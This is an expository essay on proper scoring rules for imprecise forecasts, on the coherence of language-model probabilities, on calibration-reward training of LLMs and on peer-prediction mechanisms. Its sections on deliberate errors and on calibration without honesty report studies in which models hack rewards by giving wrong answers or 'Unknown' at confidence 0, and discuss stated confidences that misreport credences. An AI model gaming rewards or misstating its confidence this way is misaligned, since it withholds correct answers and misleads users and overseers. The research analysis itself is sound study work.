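They drop strict immodesty and require only that a rational person count her own belief among the rational ones. This severely limits what a score can elicit. Given a few other plausible conditions, such as that adding worse estimates to a set can't make it more accurate, they prove that every range must get the same penalty as some single number inside it. If that number is the midpoint, then [0.3, 0.7], [0, 1] and 0.5 get the same penalty. They accept this because they think the case for imprecise beliefs rests on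 the quality of the evidence, not on accuracy.

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane replaced the single numerical score with a lexicographic rule, which compares reports on one criterion and turns to the next only to break ties. The rule is strictly proper for the lower and upper probabilities of one event. Konek (2023), in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts*, points out that developers need a real-valued loss with a gradient to train neural networks by standard methods, so the lexicographic rule is of little use to them.

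*IP Scoring Rules* (Konek, 2019) instead rejects admissibility. It proposes that the penalty for a range be α times the lowest penalty of any number in it, plus (1 − α) times the highest. The first term rewards including accurate estimates, and the second rewards excluding inaccurate ones. With α = 0.7 and the Brier score, the range [0.3, 0.7] gets a penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on either heads or tails, while a precise 0.5 gets 0.25.

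So a forecaster who believes [0.3, 0.7] can now do well by reporting that range, but so can a forecaster who is certain that the coin is fair, because the range scores better than 0.5 whichever way the coin lands. At α = 0.5 the range has a loss of 0.29 and the precise report does better. For α of at least 0.5, the best range centred on 0.5 extends α − 0.5 to either side. Its width depends on the designer's choice of α and not on the forecaster's evidence.

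Konek replies that designers should first learn about each forecaster and choose α to suit her, just as precise scoring rules need tailoring when, for example, the forecaster is risk-averse. On this view, two people with the same evidence may have ranges of different widths because they care differently about avoiding error. That may be true, but tailoring α to each forecaster doesn't help when one forecaster faces both coins. No single α leaves both 0.5 and [0.3, 0.7] undominated, so one of her honest reports will always be a mistake.

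In the 2023 paper, Konek accepts that scores for ranges will encourage some tactical reporting and argues that this can be useful. If an expert is so afraid of error that her ranges are too wide to act on, a score that pushes her towards narrower ones may help the people who rely on her. But such a score does not guarantee that she reports what she believes.

### Changing the mechanism

Singh and colleagues keep a numerical score and include the person who will act on the forecast. She needs a method for turning a range into a decision, such as averaging or assuming the worst. If she announces the method in advance and pays the forecaster a share of the resulting payoff, the honest report is a best report but not the only one. Under averaging, for instance, reporting 0.5 leads to the same decision as reporting [0.3, 0.7]. They prove that this problem remains for any announced method that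 ranks one action above another whenever the first has a higher expected payoff under every probability in the range.

Their solution is to announce only a lottery over methods. For a yes/no question it works as follows.

1. The forecaster reports a lower and an upper probability.
2. The decision-maker draws a random weight between 0 and 1 and uses it to mix the two into a single probability.
3. She takes the best action for that probability, and the forecaster receives a share of the payoff.

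Suppose the payoff is the negative Brier penalty, and the forecaster uses the same random weight to mix the ends of her own range. For each weight, she then has a single credence, and she maximizes her expected payoff by reporting ends whose mixture equals it. Only reporting [0.3, 0.7] does this for every weight. If all weights are equally likely, reporting 0.5 would lower her expected payoff by 0.013 on average, which is the variance of a number drawn uniformly from 0.3 to 0.7.

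The scheme therefore relies on the forecaster adopting the decision-maker's weights to judge her own range. The cautious forecaster doesn't, so she would still report 0.5, as would someone who privately averages her range. The decision must also be fine-grained. An engineer choosing only between adding steel and leaving a design alone might act identically on 0.3 and 0.35, in which case both reports would earn the same payoff. Singh and colleagues leave applications to machine learning for future work.

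Schervish and colleagues study another approach, which is to identify all the single forecasts that the forecaster would find acceptable under an ordinary strictly proper rule. If she accepts exactly those that are best according to some probability in her set, the accepted forecasts are the set itself, even if it has gaps. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler give an example of a set with a gap, in which someone finds a coin outside a factory whose coins each land heads either a quarter or three quarters of the time. But the cautious forecaster would again accept only one forecast. And because the rule scores one forecast at a time, it gives no forecaster a reason to list all the others she finds acceptable.

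### Inconsistent probabilities in language models

Language models often give incoherent probabilities. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reviews experiments in which researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) for the probabilities of logically related events, then combined its answers in ways that would give zero if the probabilities were coherent. The results deviated from zero systematically, much as people's do. Repeated answers to the same question also varied, especially for probabilities in the middle of the range.

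*Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses sets of logically linked questions to compare Jev, a model that supplies probabilities natively with its decisions, with the open-weight language model Qwen3.8-27B. When Jev gave probabilities for a statement and its negation, their sum differed from 1 by 0.064. For Qwen, the gap was 0.122 when the model stated its probabilities in words and 0.293 when the researchers read them from the probabilities of its answer's first token. The difference between the models remained after controlling for confidence and for noise across repeats. But Jev was still incoherent, since its probabilities for three options that covered all the possibilities added up to about 1.14.

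The dominance theorem can also show how serious an inconsistency is. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) measures incoherence by the distance to the nearest coherent set of credences, which under the Brier score is the guaranteed loss. This loss is about 0.043 for a pair of probabilities that adds up to 1.293, but only 0.002 for a pair that adds up to 1.064, so training on the total score would do little to correct the second pair. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (2025) treats any violation of the axioms as showing that a model lacks the capacity for robust probabilistic reasoning, which seems too strict for a discrepancy as small as the second pair's.

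Some inconsistencies only appear when a question is broken into cases. Suppose a model gives a 90% chance that the soil under a bridge is firm, a 98% chance that the design is sound if the soil is firm, and a 50% chance that it is sound if the soil isn't. The overall probability that the design is sound should then be 0.9 × 0.98 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 93.2%. If the model answers 97% when asked directly, its answers violate the law of total probability. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models against this law, using hidden variables that the models had to infer from context. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold between models. Persistent incoherence was specific to certain items and unrelated to how long a model reasoned. It also predicted wrong answers, so it is a useful warning when the outcome is not yet known.

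### What an honest report would be

If a model has credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, its honest reports are 0.6 and 0.6. Also pointing out the conflict would be more helpful. Reporting 0.5 twice would score better, but it would be honest only if the model had first changed its credences to match.

It is less clear that the numbers in these experiments are credences. The two ways of reading Qwen's probabilities gave different results from the same weights, and where the results differ, at most one can be the model's credence.

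In *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints*, Zhu and Yan (2025) trained a second network on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text internally, from open-weight models. They required the probabilities it extracted for an event and its opposite to add up to one. These probabilities were more coherent than the ones the models stated, and close to the true ones. The coherence is partly a result of the method's constraint. The accuracy is more informative, because it suggests that the models contained the information for better answers than they gave.

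Whether the stated numbers were therefore dishonest depends on whether the model itself uses the extracted ones. If the extracted numbers also guide its other answers and choices, there is good reason to call them its credences, and the stated numbers misreport them. If only an outside researcher with a second network can compute them, the model may have no better credence than the one it states. Smolin and Wilder successfully predicted responses from one inferred number, which is some evidence that stable credences underlie varied answers.

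If a model's answers vary between 0.4 and 0.6 depending on how a question is worded, a range may be its most honest report. But the impossibility results would be an obstacle to training a model to report ranges, since an ordinary score would not reward the right range over every other report.

Coherence checks take little effort and don't require known outcomes, so developers can run them on any set of linked questions. But they can't establish honesty. A model with credence 0.6 that a bridge design is sound could report 0.97 for "sound" and 0.03 for "not sound" and still pass, because the two reports sum to 1.

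## Training language models with scoring-rule rewards

Developers often train language models on questions with known answers, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. This method, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, makes models better at mathematics and programming. But the reward doesn't depend on the model's confidence, and when the model is uncertain, guessing earns more on average than declining to answer.

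### Why rewarding accuracy encourages guessing

Suppose a user asks for a little-known person's birthday, and the model's most probable date has a credence of only 0.01. If a correct date earns 1 and any other response earns 0, naming that date has an expected reward of 0.01, while "I don't know" earns 0. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare this to an exam that gives no marks for blanks, where unsure students guess or bluff. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that if abstaining always scores 0 and some answer would score 1, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever the model believes.

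Most popular benchmarks grade this way too, and developers use them to choose between models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained more and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

The remedy is an old one from human exams: a penalty for wrong answers. If abstaining earns 0 and an error costs t/(1 − t), a model with credence p in its answer has an expected reward of

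p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t),

which is positive only if p is above t. A penalty of 3 makes it worth answering above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. Because the right threshold depends on the stakes, Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the question.

They tested this with four 2025 models and a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions included a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

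Some false answers come from an earlier stage of training, in which models learn to predict text under the logarithmic score. That score is strictly proper, but if someone's birthday is missing from the training text, a model can at best spread its probability over many dates. When it writes an answer, it gives one date without the probability. Kalai and colleagues prove, in a simplified setting, that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a calibrated model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

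### Rewarding an answer and a confidence together

An error penalty reveals only whether the model's credence is above t. To learn the credence itself, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model for an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), gives a reward of

c − (q − c)²,

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier penalty on the stated confidence.

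If the model has credence p in its answer, the average of c is p and the expected Brier penalty is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The expected reward is therefore

p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The model maximizes its expected reward by stating q = p, which gives it p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer it thinks most likely to be correct. An answer with credence 0.7 has an expected reward of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for an answer with credence 0.4.

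The correctness term is essential because a model chooses its answer, and so chooses the event that the Brier rule scores, whereas a weather forecaster can't choose whether it rains. With the Brier penalty alone, honestly reporting a credence of p gives an expected reward of −p(1 − p). That is −0.21 for an answer with credence 0.7, but 0 for an answer the model knows is wrong. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on this penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with confidence 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy.

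Replacing the Brier penalty in RLCR with the logarithmic score brings back the incentive to give a deliberately wrong answer. The expected reward for an honest confidence is then p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0 earns 0. The deliberate error has the higher expected reward whenever the model's credence in its best answer is below about 0.65. The model's stated confidence is honest in both cases, but below that threshold it withholds its best answer.

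### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information needed to answer. To measure expected calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy, weighted by group size.

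| Reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier stating the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

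On HotpotQA, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward, since prompting the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty first reduced its error only to 0.34.

On datasets the model hadn't trained on, RLCR's calibration error was 0.21, seven times as high as on HotpotQA. That was still much lower than after training on correctness alone, which left the model worse calibrated than before training. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on other datasets.

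*RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) repeated the mathematics training on other models and found a larger drop in accuracy. A version of Llama-8B averaged 59.5% on mathematics after training on correctness alone and 52.1% after RLCR. The p² result implies that a model that maximises the reward would lose no accuracy, so the drop presumably arises because training stops short of the maximum.

### When deliberate errors pay

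Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, work out which rewards remove the incentive for deliberate errors. Let f(q) be the reward for a correct answer with stated confidence q, and g(q) the reward for a wrong one. They call a scheme non-hackable if f rises with q, g falls with q, the honest confidence is the only best report, and the best expected reward rises with p. Three conditions are enough:

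1. f′(q)/(1 − q) and −g′(q)/q are equal at every q. Call their common value k(q).
2. k(q) is positive for every q between 0 and 1.
3. As q approaches 0, a correct answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The first two conditions make the scheme strictly proper. The derivative of the model's expected reward with respect to q is p f′(q) + (1 − p) g′(q), which equals k(q)(p − q). This is positive when q is below p and negative when q is above it, so the expected reward is highest at q = p.

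The third condition removes the incentive to answer wrongly. If the model switches to a slightly likelier answer and still reports its confidence honestly, its expected reward changes at the rate f(p) − g(p). This difference is smallest near p = 0, because f rises and g falls as p increases. If it isn't negative there, it is positive everywhere else.

RLCR only just meets the third condition, because a correct answer and a wrong one both earn 0 when the stated confidence q is 0. Doubling the Brier penalty violates the condition, since a correct answer at q = 0 then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. Under the logarithmic score, the penalty for a correct answer grows without limit as q approaches 0, so no fixed bonus for correctness is large enough. A developer can avoid this problem by barring confidences very close to 0 or 1 and giving the score a small enough weight.

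RLCR is also a version of the exam with an error penalty. Suppose an examiner draws the threshold t at random after the model has stated q. If q is above t, the model's answer counts, and earns 1 if correct and −t/(1 − t) if wrong. Otherwise the examiner treats the model as abstaining. If she draws t with density 2(1 − t), which makes low thresholds more likely, the average reward is exactly RLCR's. Tan and colleagues prove that every non-hackable scheme is a weighted combination of such exams, plus a constant for correct answers and an equal or smaller constant for wrong answers.

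They then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with different rewards. The table gives its accuracy on HotpotQA questions with two source paragraphs removed at random, and on the easier part of DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
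| Correctness with doubled Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Correctness with logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled Brier penalty, deliberate errors raise the expected reward only when the model's credence in its best answer is below 0.5. Accuracy on HotpotQA fell by about a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as one would expect if the model gave up when it was unsure. Models that hacked the reward sometimes answered "Unknown" with confidence 0.

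Models didn't always learn to exploit the hackable rewards. When the HotpotQA questions kept all their paragraphs, neither hackable reward reduced accuracy by more than about one point. Damani and colleagues also saw no hacking when they used the logarithmic score on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues don't establish why hacking occurs in some cases and not others. A non-hackable reward doesn't guarantee good answers either, since one that Tan and colleagues used reached only 33.1% accuracy on the easy DeepMath problems.

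### Several answers and free text

A model that reports only one answer and its confidence leaves out the alternatives. A doctor may want to know that the model assigns 40% to tuberculosis, 30% to pneumonia and 30% to bronchitis. Scoring a distribution over every possible answer is impractical when the answers are free text, so *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) asks for a short list of answers with a confidence for each. The reward is the number of correct answers minus the average Brier penalty. With three answers and honest confidences, an answer with credence p adds p − p(1 − p)/3 to the expected reward. This rises with p, so the model still gets a higher expected reward for listing more likely answers.

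They trained Qwen3-8B this way on a medical dataset in which several diagnoses can count as correct. The model's lists of three contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, against 0.65 for three separate answers from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. But its first answer was correct 43% of the time, against 55% for the ordinary model. On programming tasks, the list-writing model did better on both measures.

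Longer text, such as a review of a student's proof, has no single event to score. A developer could ask another language model to compare the review with an expert's, but invented comments may then raise the expected score. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules*, build on a method by Yifan Wu and Jason Hartline that turns text into reports a proper rule can score:

1. A language model summarises the instructors' reviews as a list of points, such as "the base case is correct".
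2. For each point, it records whether the student's review agrees, disagrees or doesn't mention it. Silence counts as reporting how often the point holds across the instructors' reviews.
3. A proper rule scores each point against the instructor's review of the same work, and a weighted average gives the total.

This scheme is proper if the language model reads the instructor's text correctly and reverses the student's meaning no more than half the time. The proof also assumes that the student either knows each point for certain or knows only its usual frequency, so the scheme doesn't elicit degrees of confidence such as "probably correct". Lu and colleagues add a way to choose the proper rule of this form that best matches instructors' own marks. They tested it on reviews by students and didn't use it to train a language model.

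### Training on forecasts that have resolved

The answer to a forecasting question is unknown when the model makes its prediction but becomes known later. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) turned news events from July 2024 to January 2026 into 8,041 yes/no questions. They gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B only information from before a cutoff date and scored its probability against what happened. Xu et al. (2026) point out in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* the risk that a resolved question may already be in a model's original training data.

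Turtel and colleagues trained five versions of the model, each with a different strictly proper scoring rule. On 965 new questions, the original model had a Brier score of 0.186 and a calibration error of 0.110. The versions trained with the Brier and log rules both had a Brier score of 0.165, with calibration errors of 0.057 and 0.043 respectively. The version trained with a rule that gives most weight to probabilities near 0.5 did worst of the five, with a Brier score of 0.173 and a calibration error of 0.095.

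All five rules have the same best report, but they penalise errors differently, which matters when training hasn't fully maximised the model's reward. The main comparison used only one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

The training algorithm can also remove a proper rule's incentive for honest forecasts. In the widely used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the model answers each question several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. The standard version divides each score's difference from that average by the spread of scores within the group. If a group contains two forecasts, the better one always gets +1 and the worse one −1, however close their scores were.

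The division recreates the contest with a single winner, in which a forecast of 0.9 beats an honest 0.7 whenever the event happens. Without the division, the 0.9 forecast's larger but less frequent losses outweigh its wins. Turtel and colleagues left out the division to preserve the proper rule's incentives.

Single outcomes still give a noisy signal, because unlikely events sometimes happen. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports better learning when the target is the price in a busy prediction market instead of the final outcome. However, a model trained to minimise the squared distance between its report and the price does best by reporting the price it expects, which differs from its credence in the event if it thinks the market is wrong.

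The best AI forecasters now match top human forecasters on standard questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of the ten best bots with ten professionals from Metaculus. On a scale where 0 means equal performance, the bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. The summer 2026 gap was far from statistically significant, although four of the professionals each beat every bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found probable parity on another benchmark, ForecastBench, in July.

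*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the leading systems are usually specialised and have added forecasting software, so their results don't show how much scoring-rule training contributes. It is also unclear how well these systems do on less standard questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash.

### Calibration without honesty

These experiments compare a model's stated probabilities with outcomes. That comparison matters for users who want reliable probabilities, but a model can do well on it without reporting its credences.

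In the test set of Turtel and colleagues, 28.5% of the events happened. A model that answered 28.5% to every question would have no calibration error, even if its own estimates varied from question to question. The Brier score does penalise this strategy, since the model's score would be 0.204, worse than the untrained model's. In the work of Damani and colleagues, a model trained only on correctness did something similar by accident. It stated confidences of 85% to 100% on everything, and looked well calibrated on one dataset because about 90% of its answers there were correct.

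In the HotpotQA experiment, a separate classifier saw only the question and the first model's written solution, and learned how often such solutions are correct. Its calibration error was 0.07, not far from RLCR's 0.03. A confidence estimate can therefore be well calibrated without coming from the answering model's beliefs, and an RLCR model might produce its confidence in much the same way as the classifier.

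Calibration can improve even under a reward that honest reports don't maximize. Lee and Lee have the model state a second confidence, in the reasoning behind its answer. The reward penalizes any gap between the two confidences when the answer is correct, and high confidence in the reasoning when the answer is wrong. With both penalties at full weight, a model with credence 0.7 in its answer would maximize its expected reward by stating about 0.58. Yet this reward gave lower calibration error than RLCR on every model they tested, including on unfamiliar datasets. Models tend to be overconfident on unfamiliar data, so a reward that favors lower stated confidence can bring their reports closer to their actual accuracy.

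An honest model can also be badly calibrated. If it is 95% sure of answers that are correct only 60% of the time, stating 95% is honest. A scoring-rule reward will push the stated confidence towards 60%, whether or not the model becomes less sure.

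## Peer prediction: scoring answers against other answers

A scoring rule needs an outcome, but for many questions nobody learns it in time to pay anyone. For example, no later event will settle whether an essay is well argued. Peer prediction uses another person's report in place of the outcome and pays people according to how well their own answers predict it.

Paying people to agree, the obvious version of peer prediction, doesn't work when one answer is common. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005), the paper that named the method, gives an example in which a buyer who had a bad experience with a product still thinks there is a 54% chance that the next buyer had a good one. If she is paid only for agreeing with the next buyer's rating, she does best by saying that her experience was good too.

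### The original mechanism

Suppose students grade one another's essays. Each essay is equally likely to be good or bad. A student who reads it carefully forms a high opinion with probability 0.8 if it is good and 0.3 if it is bad. The student then reports "high" or "low". The teacher and students know these probabilities, but the teacher hasn't read the essay. The mechanism has three steps.

1. For each student, the teacher picks another student who graded the same essay, called the reference rater.
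2. The teacher uses the first student's report to calculate the probability that the reference rater will say "high".
3. The teacher scores that probability, under a strictly proper rule, against what the reference rater said.

The student never has to state a probability. If she has a high opinion, the essay is good with probability 0.4/0.55 = 0.73, so the reference rater also has a high opinion with probability 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3 = 0.66. If she has a low opinion, the probability that the reference rater has a high one is 0.41. She is therefore scored on a forecast of 0.66 if she says "high" and 0.41 if she says "low".

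Suppose the reference rater is honest and the teacher uses the logarithmic score, which is the log of the probability given to what happened, so higher is better. A student with a high opinion expects a score of 0.66 ln 0.66 + 0.34 ln 0.34 = −0.64 if she says so, and 0.66 ln 0.41 + 0.34 ln 0.59 = −0.77 if she lies. With a low opinion, she expects −0.68 for honesty and −0.81 for lying. Honesty is therefore her best reply to an honest reference rater. If everyone is honest, nobody gains by being the only one to lie, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium.

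Miller and colleagues prove this for any strictly proper rule. The proof requires that different opinions lead to different predictions about the reference rater, and they show that this condition fails only by coincidence.

The scores can also reward effort. A student who doesn't read the essay does best by saying "high", which earns −0.716 on average when the others are honest. Reading and reporting honestly earns −0.656. If that difference of 0.06 is too small to make reading worthwhile, the teacher can multiply all the scores by a large enough constant without changing which report is best.

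### Equilibria in which nobody reads

Suppose instead that every student always says "high". Each is then scored on a forecast that gives a 0.66 probability to another student saying "high", which is certain to happen, so each scores ln 0.66 = −0.41. A student who said "low" would score ln 0.41 = −0.89, so nobody gains by switching. This is therefore also an equilibrium, and it gives everyone a higher score than the honest one without anyone having to do the reading. If everyone always says "low", each scores −0.53, which is also higher than the honest score.

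Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) argue in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that such uninformative equilibria are inevitable. If nobody else's report depends on the essay, a student has no reason to base hers on it. The paper describes the experimental evidence on people as mixed. Several studies found honest reporting, and one found that participants colluded on an uninformative equilibrium.

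Miller and colleagues suggest choosing the reference raters at random after the reports are in, and calling in an outside expert when the ratings look suspicious. They also show how to balance the payments so that whatever one student earns comes from another. Students then can't all profit from always saying "high", but doing so would still save them the effort of reading.

### Repairs and what they assume

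Later designers tried to make honesty the best-paid equilibrium, and to manage without a teacher who knows all the probabilities.

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum (2004) asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of what share of people will give each answer. It rewards both accurate predictions and answers that are "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. The reward for an answer is the log of the ratio of its actual share to the geometric mean of its predicted shares.

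This works because people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than others do. In the essay example, students with a high opinion predict that 66% of the class will share it, while the others predict 41%. Suppose a large class reads a good essay and 80% say "high". The geometric mean of their predictions is 60.3%, so "high" scores ln(0.80/0.603) = 0.28 and "low" scores −0.63. For a bad essay, "high" scores −0.46 and "low" scores 0.34. A student with a high opinion thinks the essay is good with probability 0.73, so her expected score is 0.08 for saying "high" and −0.37 for "low".

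The teacher no longer needs to know the prior, the probabilities that people start from, but the students must still share one. The crowd must also be very large, and Gao and colleagues note that the honest equilibrium is guaranteed only with infinitely many people. A later version by Jens Witkowski and David Parkes works with three people. It takes the second person's prediction, moves it up if the first person says "high" and down if the first person says "low", and scores the result against the third person's answer.

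Multi-task mechanisms, which began with work by Dasgupta and Ghosh in 2013, compare students across several essays. In one version, a student gets a point for agreeing with another student on an essay, minus the rate at which the two would agree by chance, given how often each says "high" about other essays. Honest students in the example agree 63% of the time and would agree by chance 50.5% of the time, so they average 0.125 points. Students who always say "high" agree every time, but their chance rate is also 100%, so they get nothing. For this to work, the essays must be similar, and each student must treat them all the same way.

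*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong, 2016) explains why such schemes work. A student's reward should be the mutual information between her report and another student's, which measures how much one report helps to predict the other. For example, a forecaster who knows only that 55% of reports are "high" gets an average log score of −0.688 when predicting a report. A forecaster who has also seen another honest report on the same essay gets −0.656. The mutual information is the difference between these scores, 0.032.

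A student can't raise this number by adding noise to her opinion, ignoring it, or changing it in any other way before reporting it. Kong shows that the original mechanism, the Bayesian Truth Serum and the scheme of Dasgupta and Ghosh all fit the framework. The guarantee requires many questions.

### Saying the opposite pays as well

A consistent relabelling loses no information. If every student says "high" when she means "low" and "low" when she means "high", they still agree 63% of the time, the rate expected by chance is still 50.5%, and the mutual information is still 0.032. A student who inverts her reports while everyone else is honest gets the same mutual-information score as if she were honest. She would average −0.125 under the agreement score, which depends on whether the words match.

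To break the tie, the teacher needs something that connects the words to the essays. In the original mechanism, the known probabilities provide a weak connection. High opinions are slightly more common than low ones, so a class that inverts everything averages −0.668 instead of −0.656. If the two opinions were equally common, the tie would be exact. A few essays of known quality would expose the inversion much more clearly. Convention also helps, since students already use "high" to mean high and would have to coordinate to switch, but in that case the convention, rather than the payment, selects the honest equilibrium.

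### Cheap signals that everyone can see

Gao and colleagues found a more serious problem. The proofs assume that a student's only information about each essay is her considered opinion of it. But she and everyone else can also see at a glance how long it is. Suppose half the essays are long, length is unrelated to quality, and every student says "high" if the essay is long.

| What every student reports | Original mechanism (log score) | Agreement minus chance | Mutual information |
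|---|---|---|---|
| Her honest opinion | −0.66 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| Always "high" | −0.41 | 0 | 0 |
| The opposite of her opinion | −0.67 | 0.125 | 0.032 |
| "High" if the essay is long | −0.47 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

The repaired schemes remove the reward for always saying "high", but they reward reporting length far more than reporting quality. Length is a better basis for prediction because students never disagree about it.

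Gao and colleagues prove that no mechanism can fix this using the reports alone. A mechanism without access to the truth or to the distribution of opinions can't guarantee that everyone scores at least as well by reporting honestly as in every other equilibrium, because it can't distinguish the intended signal from another signal that the reporters share.

Their solution is to have a teaching assistant grade some of the essays. With a fixed probability, a student's pay depends on how well the grade she gives matches the assistant's, and otherwise she gets a flat fee. Her pay no longer depends on what the other students do, so honesty can be a dominant strategy, meaning her best choice whatever they do. Gao and colleagues report that a system like this worked well over three years of a large class.

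They prove that replacing the flat fee with peer prediction increases the number of checks needed, under a condition that every suitable peer-prediction mechanism they know of satisfies. Suppose that agreeing with the assistant earns one point, that the assistant judges as accurately as a careful student, and that the effort of reading an essay is equivalent to losing 0.01 points. Careful students agree with the assistant 63% of the time, while those who always say "high" agree 55% of the time. With a flat fee for unchecked essays, checking 12.5% of essays is enough to make reading worthwhile. If the teacher instead rewards agreement between students on unchecked essays, minus the agreement expected by chance, she must check about 76% before honesty is worth as much to students as reporting length, because the checks must now outweigh the reward for coordinating as well as the effort of reading.

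Another scheme, by Luca de Alfaro and colleagues (2015), needs only a few checks by the assistant. The assistant checks a top layer of students, whose grades are used to check the next layer, and so on down. Honesty is then the only equilibrium, but every student has to know which layer she is in.

### Scoring language models against each other

Developers have a similar problem when the model they want to grade is more capable than any available judge. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to grade such models without knowing the right answers.

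1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. One participant is the source, whose answer is being scored. Another is the target, whose answer has to be predicted.
3. A separate model, the expert, gives the probability of the target's exact answer twice, once after reading the source's answer and once without it.
4. The source's score is the log of the first probability minus the log of the second.
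5. Every pair of participants takes a turn, with every expert, and the scores are added up.

An answer gets a positive score if it made the target's answer easier to predict. In the essay example, a source who says "high" would score ln(0.66/0.55) = 0.19 if the target also said "high" and −0.29 if not. The average score over honest reports is 0.032, which is again the mutual information.

Before each prediction, the expert sees three earlier questions with the source's and target's answers, to learn how they tend to answer. The answers typically run to 300–1,000 words and include the reasoning, so the score depends mostly on the reasoning. The design also includes a logarithmic score to reward the expert for honest probabilities, but Qiu and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments because they expected such weak experts to be honest anyway.

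### The two theorems

The first theorem assumes that each participant has one private answer, and that all participants and experts share a prior over these answers. Under these assumptions, it is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to be honest, and no other equilibrium gives a participant a higher expected score. Honesty is an equilibrium because an expert predicts the target best, on average, from the source's actual answer. No other equilibrium gives a higher expected score because an honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the targets' answers, which no manipulation can increase.

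The second part relies on experts who adapt to participants' behavior. If every participant always says "high", an adaptable expert predicts "high" with certainty whether or not it sees the source's answer, and the source earns nothing. An expert who assumes the answers are honest would still use the probabilities 0.66 and 0.55, and each source would earn 0.19, about six times the honest average. The three earlier questions give an expert some chance to notice the pattern, but the theorem assumes that it does. The theorem also states that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward for every agent, but the proof covers only participants. Experts would score higher if all the answers were identical and therefore easy to predict.

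Qiu and colleagues call the shared prior unrealistic, and their second theorem replaces it. Participants and experts may now have different priors, as long as all the priors are drawn independently from the same distribution. Let I be a limit on how much one participant's answer can change the log probability of another's, and L a limit on how much two priors can disagree about the log probability of an answer. If there are A possible answers, and the numbers of participants and of experts are both at least

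16(I + L)/ε × ln((I + L)/ε + A/δ),

then with probability 1 − δ nobody can gain more than ε by deviating from honesty. A large and varied pool makes it unprofitable to tailor a lie to particular readers.

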